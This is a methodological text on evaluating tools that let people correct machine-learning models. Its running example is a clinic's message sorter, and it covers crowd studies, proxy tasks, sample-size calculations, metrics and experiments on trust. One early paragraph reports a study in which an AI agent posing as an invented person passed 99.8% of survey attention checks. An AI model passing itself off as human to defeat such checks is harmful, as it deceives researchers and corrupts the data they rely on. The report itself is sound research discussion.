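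Crowd workers are useful for testing an interface because they misread labels, overlook buttons and lose patience. They are also numerous, and a comparison needs many testers because two people can have very different experiences with the same software. In *SimulatorArena*, two workers who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of cases. Collecting the data cost about $10,000, or roughly $11 per conversation.

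The drawback of crowd workers is that some rush. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list the usual protections: requiring certain qualifications, training people before the task, asking several people the same question, and adding questions with obvious answers to catch those who aren't reading. One experiment on food and AI included the question "What color is the sky?" and excluded 17 of its 200 participants for their answers to this and another common-sense question.

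These questions catch careless people but no longer catch software. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that a participant is human, though this result doesn't show how many participants in ordinary studies are programs. Recorded clicks aren't proof either, since *UXAgent*'s simulated users clicked through a real website. *HumanStudy-Bench* suggests that a sample full of language models would produce wrong results, not just less precise ones. For a study that will influence a decision, the clinic should recruit at least some participants whose identity it can confirm, for example in a short video call.

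Pay affects the answers too. A flat fee per task rewards speed. A bonus for good work gives people a reason to try, but a crowd worker who misses an infection in an invented message loses only a few cents, while a nurse who misses a real one may delay a patient's treatment. Crowd workers may correct too little, or accept a false alarm rate that would soon exhaust a nurse. Research on trust has similar limits. Honeycutt and colleagues, for instance, studied crowd workers and students.

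### HINT: rehearsing a changing model with crowd workers

Most crowd studies last a few minutes and test one version of a model, but a correction tool and its users both change as the tool is used. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) presents a crowd test that accounts for these changes and can be run before release. A team supplies a working prototype, a realistic task and a plan for how the AI's performance should change. Each participant completes several sessions and answers a short questionnaire after each one. The software then compiles a report on what participants did and thought.

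The researchers tried it on two features of an email program, one that flagged messages mentioning an event and one that ranked search results. Everyone first did two calibration sessions, which measured how well they did the task without AI, and then four sessions with it.

The researchers recruited 400 workers, 50 for each of eight tests. They paid each worker $5, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents per session for good performance, which comes to at most $3,200 before the platform's fees. They kept data from 313 people after dropping those who didn't finish, those who failed to find the right message in all six search sessions, and those who flagged implausibly few or many events every time.

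Excluding people for poor results is risky when the aim is to test an interface. Someone who fails six times may be inattentive, or may have found the program impossible to use, and the team needs to know about the second possibility. Looking at how such people spent their time would help the team tell the two apart before excluding anyone.

Calibration was useful when the team compared a better and a worse event detector. The workers who got the better one were significantly less accurate before they had any AI, but by the last session both groups performed about equally well. Without the first two sessions, the better detector would have looked no better than the worse one, although it had helped its users more.

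In another pair of tests, the AI's quality changed halfway through. People noticed when search improved and relied on it more, but their behaviour and ratings barely changed when the event detector improved from an F1 of 0.5 to 0.8. One worker explained, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it." This matters for the clinic because its sorter will be at its worst in the first weeks, when it most needs corrections. A nurse who gives up on it then may not notice later improvements.

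The researchers scripted all of these changes in HINT, so participants didn't cause any of them. To test a correction tool, a team would have to connect people's corrections to the model. Chen and colleagues also note that novices can't stand in for the users of expert tools such as medical software. Nine of the 13 practitioners they interviewed said they would use HINT. One practitioner who would not use it worked on recommendations that depend on personal context, which an outside tester lacks.

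### When the task is the problem

Recruiting the right people doesn't help if they do the wrong task. A proxy task is an artificial exercise that researchers use in place of the real task. In research on explanations, a common proxy task is predicting what the AI will decide.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

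In the proxy task, participants knew each meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. The 183 people whose answers counted spent seven minutes on average and earned $2. In the second experiment, workers from the same platform judged the meals themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help them.

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the similar photographs, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the list of ingredients. Yet the second group was better at recognising the AI's errors with the photographs, so a team that relied on that group's preference would have chosen the explanation that left more errors unnoticed.

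Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can ignore it. Using nurses as testers wouldn't remove this difference. If the clinic asks nurses to guess which pile the sorter will choose, it learns whether they understand the sorter, but not whether they will catch its mistakes while clearing an inbox. The EluciDebug experiment avoided this problem by testing both participants' understanding and the classifiers they had corrected.

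The reversal comes from one nutrition task with two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't prove that proxy tasks always mislead. But anyone who relies on a proxy task should show that it doesn't. In a third study, held in person, people explained their reasoning aloud. This helped show why they preferred one explanation, but talking may have made them think harder than usual. The clinic can ask nurses to think aloud to find out what confuses them, but should let them work in silence when measuring speed and accuracy.

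### What intended users reveal

Experts know things that designers don't, and they use tools in ways the designers didn't plan. Carrie Cai and colleagues found this while designing a search tool for pathologists, described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). The tool finds images of tissue from past patients that resemble a new sample. But the algorithm can match images that differ in the one respect that matters for a diagnosis.

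The team gave pathologists three ways to correct a search. They could select the important region of the image, pick out good examples from the results, or adjust how strongly a medical concept should be present. In the main comparison, 12 pathologists used both this version and a conventional one without these controls. With the controls, they found more useful images and trusted the algorithm more, and they preferred the new version. Their diagnoses were no less accurate, although a small loss of accuracy could easily go undetected with only 12 participants.

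The pathologists also used the controls to investigate surprising results, changing the search to work out whether they or the algorithm had made the mistake. A simulated user would not have done this, because its programmer decides in advance what a correction is for. Crowd workers couldn't have done it either without knowing what the tissue should look like. These corrections changed the current search but did not retrain the model, so the study is better evidence about control than about long-term improvement.

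In *EXMOS* (2024), Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues had healthcare experts change the training data of a model that predicted diabetes. The experts could choose which patient measurements the model used, limit the range of values it learned from, or let the software repair problems in the data. Seventy experts took part in a quantitative study and another 30 in a qualitative one.

The researchers compared three versions of the tool. One explained the model, for example by listing the factors that most influenced its predictions. Another explained the training data, including its distribution and its faults. The third did both. Explanations of the model alone didn't give the experts enough guidance on how to change the data. Explanations of the data helped them understand what their changes had done, and the combined version worked best overall.

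This result makes sense for people who know what a plausible blood sugar reading looks like. Lay participants might have found the same data displays useless, and a team testing only with them could have removed the tool's most helpful part. In a follow-up, *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), 35 healthcare experts guided the creation of artificial patient records for groups that the training data covered poorly. Their involvement reduced this imbalance without making the model less accurate.

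Even in these tests, the experts used prototypes in sessions that the researchers had arranged, not in their everyday work, and no patient's care depended on the outcome.

### The case against always using intended users

A clinic that used experts for every test would soon run out of them, even if they give the best evidence. A clinic with 15 nurses can't recruit 50 for each of eight tests, and a one-hour test with all 15 takes 15 hours of nursing away from patients. Nurses who have tried three prototypes also know the sorter too well to show how a newcomer would cope.

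Small groups miss uncommon problems. Suppose a confusing label leads one user in 20 to correct the wrong message. The chance that it affects at least one of 12 testers is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

With 100 testers, the chance rises to 99%. If the problem has nothing to do with medicine, 100 crowd workers are therefore much more likely than 12 nurses to expose it. Small groups also make it hard to compare two versions of a tool. A sample-size calculation can estimate how many nurses the clinic needs to detect a difference of a given size.

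Early tests can also lose users' goodwill. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that explanations of a faulty model can damage users' trust, and consider it safer to have developers or in-house experts give feedback while a model still has obvious bugs. People who first encountered a poor version of HINT's event detector kept ignoring it after it improved. Relying on volunteers adds a bias, because the nurses who sign up to test a new tool may be those who like new tools, and they could get better results than colleagues who have to use it later.

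None of this justifies leaving nurses out. It is a reason to save their time for questions that nobody else can answer.

### A staged plan for the clinic

The clinic can use each group where its evidence is strongest. It should start with a few nurses, even though they will do most of their work at the end, because they supply the facts needed to make the cheaper tests realistic.

| Stage | Who takes part | Question they can settle |
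|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two or three nurses, observed at work | What do nurses want to correct, and how many messages do they have time to check? |
| 2 | A script, first perfect and then with realistic mistakes | Does the update method improve the sorter on held-out messages, and how many wrong corrections can it tolerate? |
| 3 | Language models playing nurses | Does the whole tool run without breaking, and do the instructions for the study make sense? |
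| 4 | Crowd workers, with messages that need no medical knowledge | Can newcomers find the controls, and do they understand what a correction will change? |
| 5 | Nurses who haven't seen the tool, with realistic messages | Do their corrections improve the sorter in the time they have, and do they catch the errors that could harm a patient? |

The clinic can usually learn more from a failure with simulated users or crowd workers than from a success. If perfect corrections don't improve the sorter in stage 2, a hurried nurse's corrections are unlikely to, and the developers should fix the update method before anyone else spends time testing the tool. If perfect corrections do improve the sorter, the clinic knows only that improvement is possible. Similarly, if a third of crowd workers can't find the undo button, some nurses probably won't find it either, but even if every crowd worker finds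 it, a nurse may still miss it while answering the phone.

The exception is failure caused by missing knowledge. If crowd workers can't tell an urgent message from a routine one, that is little evidence about how nurses would do, so stage 4 should use a task that anyone can judge, such as sorting messages to a hotel. The clinic can then compare two wordings of the notice that appears after a correction. After showing each worker the notice, it can ask what the sorter will do with the next similar message. Predicting the sorter's behavior is a proxy task, but it is suitable here because the clinic wants to know whether people understood the notice.

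Stage 5 has to include the real decision. Nurses should clear an inbox under a time limit, with the sorter making mistakes at its usual rate and nobody pointing out the explanations. The clinic should count the messages the nurses put in the wrong pile and measure how well the sorter performs after learning from their corrections. It can also ask which version they preferred, but the answer shouldn't replace either measure.

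## Planning and running a study with intended users

In the last stage of its plan, the clinic tests the sorter with nurses who have never seen it. Because each nurse can be new to the sorter only once, the clinic needs to decide what to compare and measure before the first session.

Published evaluations are often small and narrow. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) reviewed 19 systems from 2012 to 2017 and found that most of the papers evaluated a single aspect, such as the algorithm or the interface. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) examined 71 experiments from 2012 to 2020. The median experiment had six participants, and 65% produced only qualitative results, such as comments and observations. The survey left out papers that didn't evaluate their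 tools with users, so typical practice was probably worse.

### The question and the comparison

Comments from six nurses can show what confuses them about a tool that sorts urgent messages from the rest. But if a clinic has to decide whether to let nurses adjust word weights, as in EluciDebug, or only relabel messages, it needs a question that the study's results could answer. For example, after 30 minutes of correction, does the sorter miss fewer urgent messages if nurses can adjust word weights as well as relabel?

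Scoring the sorter before and after the nurses correct it can't show that the word weights caused any improvement. Most models improve when they get more labelled examples, so the sorter might have improved just as much if the nurses had relabelled messages in a spreadsheet. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that most of the work they surveyed either used this kind of before-and-after test or compared versions of the same tool.

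Before-and-after ratings are even less reliable. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to estimate a system's accuracy after each of three rounds. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, but people checking a face detector thought it had got worse by the third round, while people checking a text classifier thought it had improved.

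A better study compares the tool with the simplest alternative, in which people only relabel examples for the same length of time. Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug this way. Researchers can also set a target for improvement and compare how long people take to reach it.

Labelling images in full sometimes works about as well as correcting a model's mistakes. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews studies of tools that learn to outline objects in images. In one study, two people used the program RootPainter and spent equal time on correcting the model's mistakes and on labelling images in full. Measurements made by the resulting models explained 80% of the variation in the true values after correction and 75% after full labelling, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both people had co-written the study, and they always did the corrections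 first, so any benefit from practice went to full labelling.

Everything else about the two conditions should match. Each nurse needs her own copy of the same starting sorter, or the third nurse will begin with one that two colleagues have already improved. Both versions should retrain on the same schedule.

A poorly designed interface can spoil an otherwise fair comparison. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made fewer errors when the software inferred their feedback from their work than when they gave it explicitly. The researchers had trouble telling whether explicit feedback was worse or its interface was harder to use. An awkward slider could make word weights look useless, so the clinic should fix such problems before the study.

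### The task and its length

A session for the clinic could run as follows.

| Minutes | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Learns the controls on practice messages and shows that she can use them |
| 30 | Corrects the sorter |
| 5 | Takes a break while the sorter retrains |
| 20 | Clears an inbox of 60 new messages with the retrained sorter |
| 10 | Predicts how the sorter will label some messages, then fills in the questionnaires |

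This duration is somewhat longer than usual. Of the 71 experiments that Sperrle and colleagues examined, 33 reported a duration, with a median of 56 minutes. About 35% of the 71 gave no information about participant training. Without training, a nurse may ignore the word weights because she doesn't understand them, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that they don't help.

The choice of messages can affect which tool performs best in a study. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe a test of ReGroup, a program that learns whom a person wants to add to a group on a social network. Searching by hand worked well for small groups, and ReGroup worked best for large, varied ones. At the clinic, word weights should help most with a new topic, such as a recalled drug, so a study that used only messages about the recall would exaggerate the value of the weights. The clinic should mostly use ordinary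 messages, include one new topic, and report the two sets of results separately.

One or two people should try the whole session first. The clinic will probably change something as a result, so it should leave the data from these trial sessions out of the analysis.

### Recruiting nurses, and how many

The clinic has 15 nurses. The three who have already helped with the design can label the test messages, and the other 12 can take part in the study. The clinic should schedule them during paid hours instead of asking for volunteers, who may be unusually keen on new software. For a similar reason, Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues (2025), in *TofuML*, recruited visitors on the spot at a public event to test a toy-like device that people teach to recognise sounds. Advance recruitment can attract people who share a technical background.

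Whether 12 nurses are enough depends on how large a difference the clinic needs to detect. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if a difference of the stated size exists. For two separate groups and a 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For a medium difference (d = 0.5), the formula gives 63 people per group, and a slightly more exact calculation gives 64.

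| Design | People in total | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 6 | 12 | 1.8 standard deviations |
| Two groups of 12 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Two groups of 64 | 128 | 0.5 |
| 12 people who each use both tools | 12 | 0.9 |
| 34 people who each use both tools | 34 | 0.5 |

Suppose the number of urgent messages that each nurse's sorter misses has a standard deviation of three across nurses. A study with two groups of 12 nurses could then reliably detect a difference of about 3.6 missed messages between the group averages, but would usually fail to detect a difference of 1.5, which could still matter to patients.

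The last two rows describe within-person designs, in which everyone uses both tools. These designs need fewer people because each nurse is compared with herself, so it matters less that some nurses are faster or more careful than others. These rows use the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores, which equals the ordinary standard deviation when the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is lower, the design loses some of its advantage.

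The drawback is carry-over, meaning that the first session affects the second. The nurse will have had practice, and she may be tired or remember the messages. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists fatigue and learning effects among the reasons user studies are hard to reproduce. The clinic can hold the sessions on different days, use two sets of messages, and vary the order. Two tools and two sets give four possible arrangements, so the clinic can assign three nurses to each.

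Varying the order doesn't remove every carry-over effect. A nurse who starts with the word weights learns which words the sorter relies on, and may choose better messages to relabel in her second session. Starting with relabelling doesn't teach her this, so the carry-over would go only one way and make relabelling look better than it is. The clinic can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, although that leaves two groups of six. For ratings, carry-over can be bad enough to rule out a within-person design. Honeycutt and colleagues showed each participant only one version of their system because experience with one would have biased opinions of the next.

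The order of the texts matters too. In Honeycutt and colleagues' first text experiment, everyone saw the same texts in the same order, which might have made the system seem to improve. The researchers repeated the experiment using each order of the three rounds equally often, and people still thought the system had improved.

### What to measure

No single measure covers both the sorter and the nurse.

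| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on held-out messages | Whether the corrected sorter handles new messages better | Whether nurses make better decisions with it |
| Improvement per action | How much each correction helps | How much work a correction takes |
| Improvement per minute | Which tool makes better use of a nurse's time | Whether she would keep correcting for months |
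| Predicting the sorter's labels | Whether her mental model is accurate | Whether she notices mistakes while working |
| Workload questionnaire | How demanding she found the session | Which control caused the difficulty |
| Acceptance of wrong labels | How often she lets the sorter's mistakes through | Why she accepted them |
| Ratings of trust or satisfaction | What she thinks of the sorter | Whether it improved |

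The held-out messages need labels from people who aren't in the study and can't see the sorter's answers. Good results on the messages that nurses corrected can't replace a test on the held-out messages. In a study that Sporring reviews, five people outlined small clusters of cells with two tools. The finished outlines were slightly more accurate with one tool (0.76 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1), but that tool did worse on new images (0.42 against 0.51).

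Actions take different amounts of time, so counting them isn't enough. In another of Sporring's examples, people improved outlines by clicking on mistakes. Deciding that an outline needed no clicks still took about four seconds, and later rounds took longer, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to find. The clinic should therefore time the whole 30 minutes, including reading, hesitation and waiting. Faster updates don't always save time either. In a test of Crayons with ten users, one algorithm took longer for each update but learned more general rules. People finished a skin-detection task in three to four minutes with this slower algorithm, but took more than ten with the faster one.

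To test whether a nurse can predict the sorter's choices, the clinic can show her 20 new messages and ask which pile the sorter will choose for each. Half should come from each pile, so that she can't do well by always answering "routine", and some should be messages the sorter gets wrong.

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The clinic should report the six ratings separately as well as their average, because a tool could reduce frustration while requiring more thought. A higher workload may be worthwhile if the nurse catches more errors.

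When each nurse has corrected her own sorter, it is hard to compare how often nurses accept wrong labels, because the sorters make different mistakes. The clinic can add a short test in which everyone sees the same 40 messages with the same prepared labels, ten of them wrong. It should also count how often nurses reject correct labels, because a nurse who rejected every label would accept no wrong ones but would get no use from the sorter.

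### When F1 falls and the sorter gets better

The clinic also has to choose how to score the held-out messages. Suppose there are 300 of these messages, 30 of them urgent, and one nurse's corrections change the results as follows.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages found | 21 | 26 |
| Urgent messages missed | 9 | 4 |
| False alarms | 9 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.46 |
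| Recall | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A team that judged the update by F1 would reject it, even though the sorter now misses four urgent messages instead of nine. The update also gives the nurses 21 more false alarms, about four for each additional urgent message found. If each takes a minute to dismiss, that is 21 minutes of extra work per 300 messages. A clinic worried about infections would probably accept this, while a company that sorts customer complaints might not. The right measure depends on how serious each kind of error is for the people involved.

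However, these numbers don't prove that the sorter learned anything. Most classifiers give each message a score and flag those above a threshold. Even without any corrections, lowering the threshold finds more urgent messages and causes more false alarms. The clinic can rule this out by comparing sorters when they flag the same number of messages. If nurses can promptly read 40 flagged messages out of 300, each sorter should flag its 40 highest-scoring messages, and the main measure should be how many urgent ones it misses.

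A test set with 30 urgent messages is also small. Suppose the updated sorter finds five urgent messages that the old one missed and loses none. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go the same way with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. Even this apparently clear improvement would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The clinic could add more urgent messages to the test set, but it would then have to adjust its estimate of precision, because urgent messages would be more common in the test set than in a real inbox.

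### Pretending that the model has updated

If nurses trust the sorter more when they can adjust its word weights, the reason may be that they like having control or that the sorter has improved. Honeycutt and colleagues separated these explanations with a feigned update, in which researchers tell people that the model is learning from them when it isn't.

One face-detection experiment had 107 participants. Some only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around faces. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The researchers had prepared all the outputs in advance, so a better model couldn't explain any difference in ratings. However, they reused data from an earlier study for two of the four conditions and collected the rest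 later, so some differences could reflect when or how people joined.

Feigning an update works only if people believe it. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants who had been promised updates whether "the system correctly uses my feedback". The average answer was 4.71 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.56, so many were probably unsure or unconvinced. The question also mixes two things, since someone might believe that the system used their feedback but used it badly. It helps to ask the comparison group as well, because in an experiment described by Sperrle and colleagues, some participants thought the model was learning from them although the set-up made this impossible.

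The method can't show whether corrections improve a model. It also prevents people from seeing what their last change did and adapting the next one, which is an important part of correction. It would fail with EluciDebug's word weights, because a nurse who dragged a bar and saw nothing move would know that something was wrong.

A fake update could also make nurses less willing to correct the real sorter if they learn that the software discarded half an hour of their corrections. If the clinic needs a fake update, it should recruit people who won't use the sorter at work, get ethical approval, and tell participants afterwards that the update was fake.

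### Analysing the results

Twelve nurses who make 40 corrections each produce 480 corrections, but these don't count as 480 independent observations. A nurse who misunderstands the slider may make the same mistake 40 times. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations with

effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of corrections per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's corrections are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 480 corrections are worth about 98 independent ones. If it is 0.3, they are worth about 38. An analysis that ignores this will report far more certainty than the data support.

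The simplest solution is to calculate one score per nurse for each tool and analyse the 12 differences. Suppose nurses' sorters miss an average of 2.0 fewer urgent messages with word weights than with relabelling alone, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3.0. The 95% confidence interval is

2.0 ± 2.20 × 3.0 / √12 = 0.1 to 3.9

where 2.20 is the standard multiplier for 12 people. The word weights probably help, but the benefit could be negligible or nearly four messages. This interval also doesn't allow for the chance that a different set of 300 messages would have favoured the other tool. If the interval had included zero, the clinic still couldn't conclude that the tools were equally good. Sporring makes this point about the RootPainter result, which establishes neither that correction is better nor that the two methods are equivalent.

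The clinic should write down its main measure and its rules for excluding people before it collects any data. If it tested seven unrelated measures at the 5% level, it would have a 30% chance of getting at least one significant result even if the tools didn't differ at all.

Some outputs, such as a drafted reply to a patient, have no single right answer. The clinic can have these graded blind, by people who don't know which tool produced each one. In three studies described by Sperrle and colleagues, participants refined the groupings made by programs that sort documents by topic. Independent raters then judged the original and refined versions without knowing which was which. Independent raters would help the clinic too, because nurses who rated their own results might favour the version they had worked on.

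Logs of what nurses did can help explain the scores, but the number of corrections doesn't reveal the number of errors. If a nurse corrects only real mistakes, then

share of messages corrected = share that are wrong × share of those she catches

If a nurse corrects six of 60 messages, she may have caught every error, or there may have been 12 and she missed half. Someone has to check a random sample of the messages she left unchanged to estimate how many errors she missed.

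Interviews can explain why a nurse missed an error or stopped using a control. They should come after the second session, because talking about the sorter could change how she uses it. The interviewer can show her two or three moments from her log, such as a slider she moved and then moved back, and ask what she was trying to do. This is easier to answer than a general question about whether she liked the tool. Boukhelifa and colleagues asked experts to bring their own data to a study, show something they already knew, and then explore a question of their own. A nurse could do the same with a type of message she knows well, which may reveal problems that the clinic's prepared messages don't.

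### Studies that last for weeks

A 75-minute session can't show whether nurses will keep correcting the sorter after the novelty wears off, or whether corrections made over a month will start to conflict with each other. Long studies are rare. Sperrle and colleagues classed only two of the 71 experiments as long-term. In another study, researchers recorded four months of use of a model-building tool at a company, then interviewed its three most active users. People who had given up on the tool could have told them more about its faults.

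The clinic could give one team of nurses the word weights four weeks before the other and compare the teams during those weeks. A flu outbreak would affect both teams, so the clinic would be less likely to mistake its effects for the tool's. But with only two teams, any other difference between them could also explain the result. On a smaller scale, Kawabe and colleagues compared their device with a screen-based version in a controlled study and then watched people use the device at a public event.

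### Writing the report

Readers need enough detail to judge the result and repeat the study. Sperrle and colleagues found that some papers didn't make clear who took part or what participants were told to do. They found participants' ages reported for only 20% of the experiments. Their reporting template covers the study's design, tasks, training, participants and analysis, and they urge researchers to state which aspects were not evaluated.

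For the sorter, the report should also include the starting model's error rates, how often it retrained, how many minutes each nurse spent, and what the comparison group could do. With only 12 nurses, the clinic can print both scores for each nurse, without names. Readers could see whether most nurses did slightly better with the word weights or two did much better and the rest did not benefit.

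## How giving corrections affects trust, effort and expectations

After spending half an hour correcting a model that sorts a clinic's messages, a nurse may trust it less, even if her corrections improved it. If she then rereads every routine message herself, the clinic gains little from the improvement. If she trusts the model too much, she will miss its mistakes. Researchers distinguish trust, which is her attitude to the model, from reliance, which is how she acts on its labels. The two usually go together, but a nurse in a hurry may rely on a model she distrusts.

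Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni noted in 2021 that two experiments published the year before had conflicting results on trust. People who could correct a weak model trusted it more in one experiment, but people who corrected a model trusted it less in the other.

### Correcting a weak model and a strong one

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked 180 crowd workers to imagine sorting their boss's email into messages about hockey and messages about baseball. The workers looked at a model's labels for 20 emails and judged whether the model would be worth using. Half of them saw an explanation that highlighted the three words that most influenced each label. Some workers could give no feedback, some gave the right label for each email, and some named the three words that should matter and the sport those words pointed to.

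This model had learned from only 16 emails and got 76.5% of a test set right. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 180 other workers and a model that had learned from 200 emails and got 94.4% right.

The researchers told people who gave feedback that the model would use it after the last email, and then asked for their ratings without showing them any new labels. Since nobody saw a correction take effect, an improved model can't explain the differences between groups, although people's hope that the model would improve might.

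With the weak model, both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and raised trust. Explanations raised frustration and lowered trust because they showed that the model was relying on poor words. People who saw explanations but could not respond to them were the worst off, though the researchers found no significant harm beyond the separate effects of seeing explanations and being unable to give feedback. The researchers had expected people to be frustrated by flaws they couldn't fix, but in their written answers people mostly complained that the model was bad.

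People who named words for the weak model trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but rated it as less able to tell the two sports apart.

With the strong model, frustration was low in every group, and neither feedback nor explanations affected it. People who had to give feedback by naming words, without seeing an explanation, trusted the model less than people who got neither feature. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without providing an explanation. That advice is sensible, but the significant difference was with the group that got neither feature, so the experiment doesn't show that adding an explanation would have restored trust.

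After the sessions, the researchers applied each person's corrections to a copy of the model. Labels raised the weak model's average accuracy to 83.6%, and words raised it to 86.2%. The strong model gained only about one percentage point from either. Asking for detailed corrections to a good model may therefore reduce trust somewhat and improve the model only a little.

### Expecting a model to improve by itself

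In the weak-model experiment, 76% of the people who named words expected the model to do better on the next set of emails, as did 59% of those who gave labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. The researchers also picked an email that the model had labelled wrongly and asked participants how the model would label it now. Of those who had given feedback, 82% thought the model would get it right, compared with 53% of those who had given none.

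Only 13% of the no-feedback group pointed out that the model had nothing to learn from. Others wrote that it would learn from its mistakes, or that such programs improve with use. One person in the second experiment thought the machine "gains consciousness". Smith-Renner and colleagues had suspected that explanations would encourage such beliefs by making the model seem reflective, but explanations had no significant effect on expectations in either experiment.

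In both experiments, people who named words expected more improvement than people who gave no feedback, while giving labels made no reliable difference. Some people who had only given labels called their feedback inadequate because they had told the model that it was wrong but not why.

A nurse could easily make the same assumption about the sorter. If she answers a misfiled message without moving it, she may think the sorter registered the mistake. When the next such message turns up in the routine pile, she may conclude that the sorter can't learn, although nobody corrected it.

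### Redrawing boxes around faces

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found the opposite in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. In research on human teams, people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. Honeycutt et al. therefore expected corrections to raise trust in a system that improved and to lower it in one that didn't.

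In the study, 153 crowd workers checked 90 photographs in three rounds. A supposed face detector had drawn a box around each face it found, and the workers marked each photograph as right or wrong. One group did only this and knew that its answers would go to the researchers. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the detector would learn from their corrections between rounds. For some people in each group, the detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. For others, it stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

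People noticed whether the detector was becoming more or less accurate. But those who redrew boxes gave lower estimates of its accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved. Both effects were small, accounting for 3.5% of the variation in the estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. Workers passed quickly over photographs the detector got right but had to stop and fix the ones it got wrong, so they could come away thinking it was mostly wrong. The extra work may also have annoyed them. The experiment can't separate these causes, because one group both redrew boxes and believed that the detector was learning, while the other did neither.

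### What the 2026 experiments add

In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues published an expanded face-detection experiment that used feigned updates to separate the effect of redrawing from the effect of being told that the detector was learning. Being told this made no significant difference to anything they measured. This suggests that the redrawing caused the 2020 result, if that result holds up.

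The evidence that giving feedback lowers trust and perceived accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, feedback on the images lowered both, whether or not the system improved, but that describes the 2020 experiment. In the expanded experiment, the system's accuracy never changed, and the form of feedback had no significant effect on trust. Its effect on estimated accuracy was borderline: the paper gives p as 0.050, but the test statistic implies about 0.057. The clearest difference was that people who redrew boxes thought the detector had deteriorated more over the session, and this result only just passed the 5% threshold.

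The lack of an effect on trust in the expanded study doesn't refute the 2020 result either. The 2020 difference in trust was about 0.45 standard deviations. By the formula for planning the clinic's study, detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes more than 75 people per group, and the expanded study had only about 53 for each form of feedback. The expanded study also shares data with the 2020 experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

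The other two experiments used text. A classifier labelled passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had contributed most. One group reviewed the results without any suggestion that the system would learn. A second group corrected the labels and rated the words. A third did the same and also replaced the system's five words with their own. In both experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and the other with 94 students, the form of feedback had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words. All the groups wrongly thought the system was improving.

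| Experiment | What people corrected | Effect of feedback on trust | Effect on perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Labels or words for 20 emails | Higher with either | Lower with words |
| The same, strong model | Labels or words for 20 emails | Lower with words and no explanation than with neither | None found |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Boxes in 90 photographs | Lower | Lower |
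| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, images | Boxes in 90 photographs | None found | Borderline, lower |
| The same, two text experiments | Labels or words for 45 passages | None found | None found |

### Facts, opinions and the wording of the question

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the effect of giving corrections depends on whether the correction is objective. Whether a face appears in a given part of a photograph is a matter of fact, so redrawing a box means fixing an obvious mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system your way of thinking. This explanation would also fit earlier research in which people were happier with systems they could adjust to their own preferences.

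Some of the results in the table don't fit. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball is nearly as factual as whether a photograph contains a face, and Smith-Renner's workers answered wrongly only 1% of the time. Yet correcting those labels raised trust in the weak model. The textbook passages also had objective labels, and people who corrected them showed no drop in trust.

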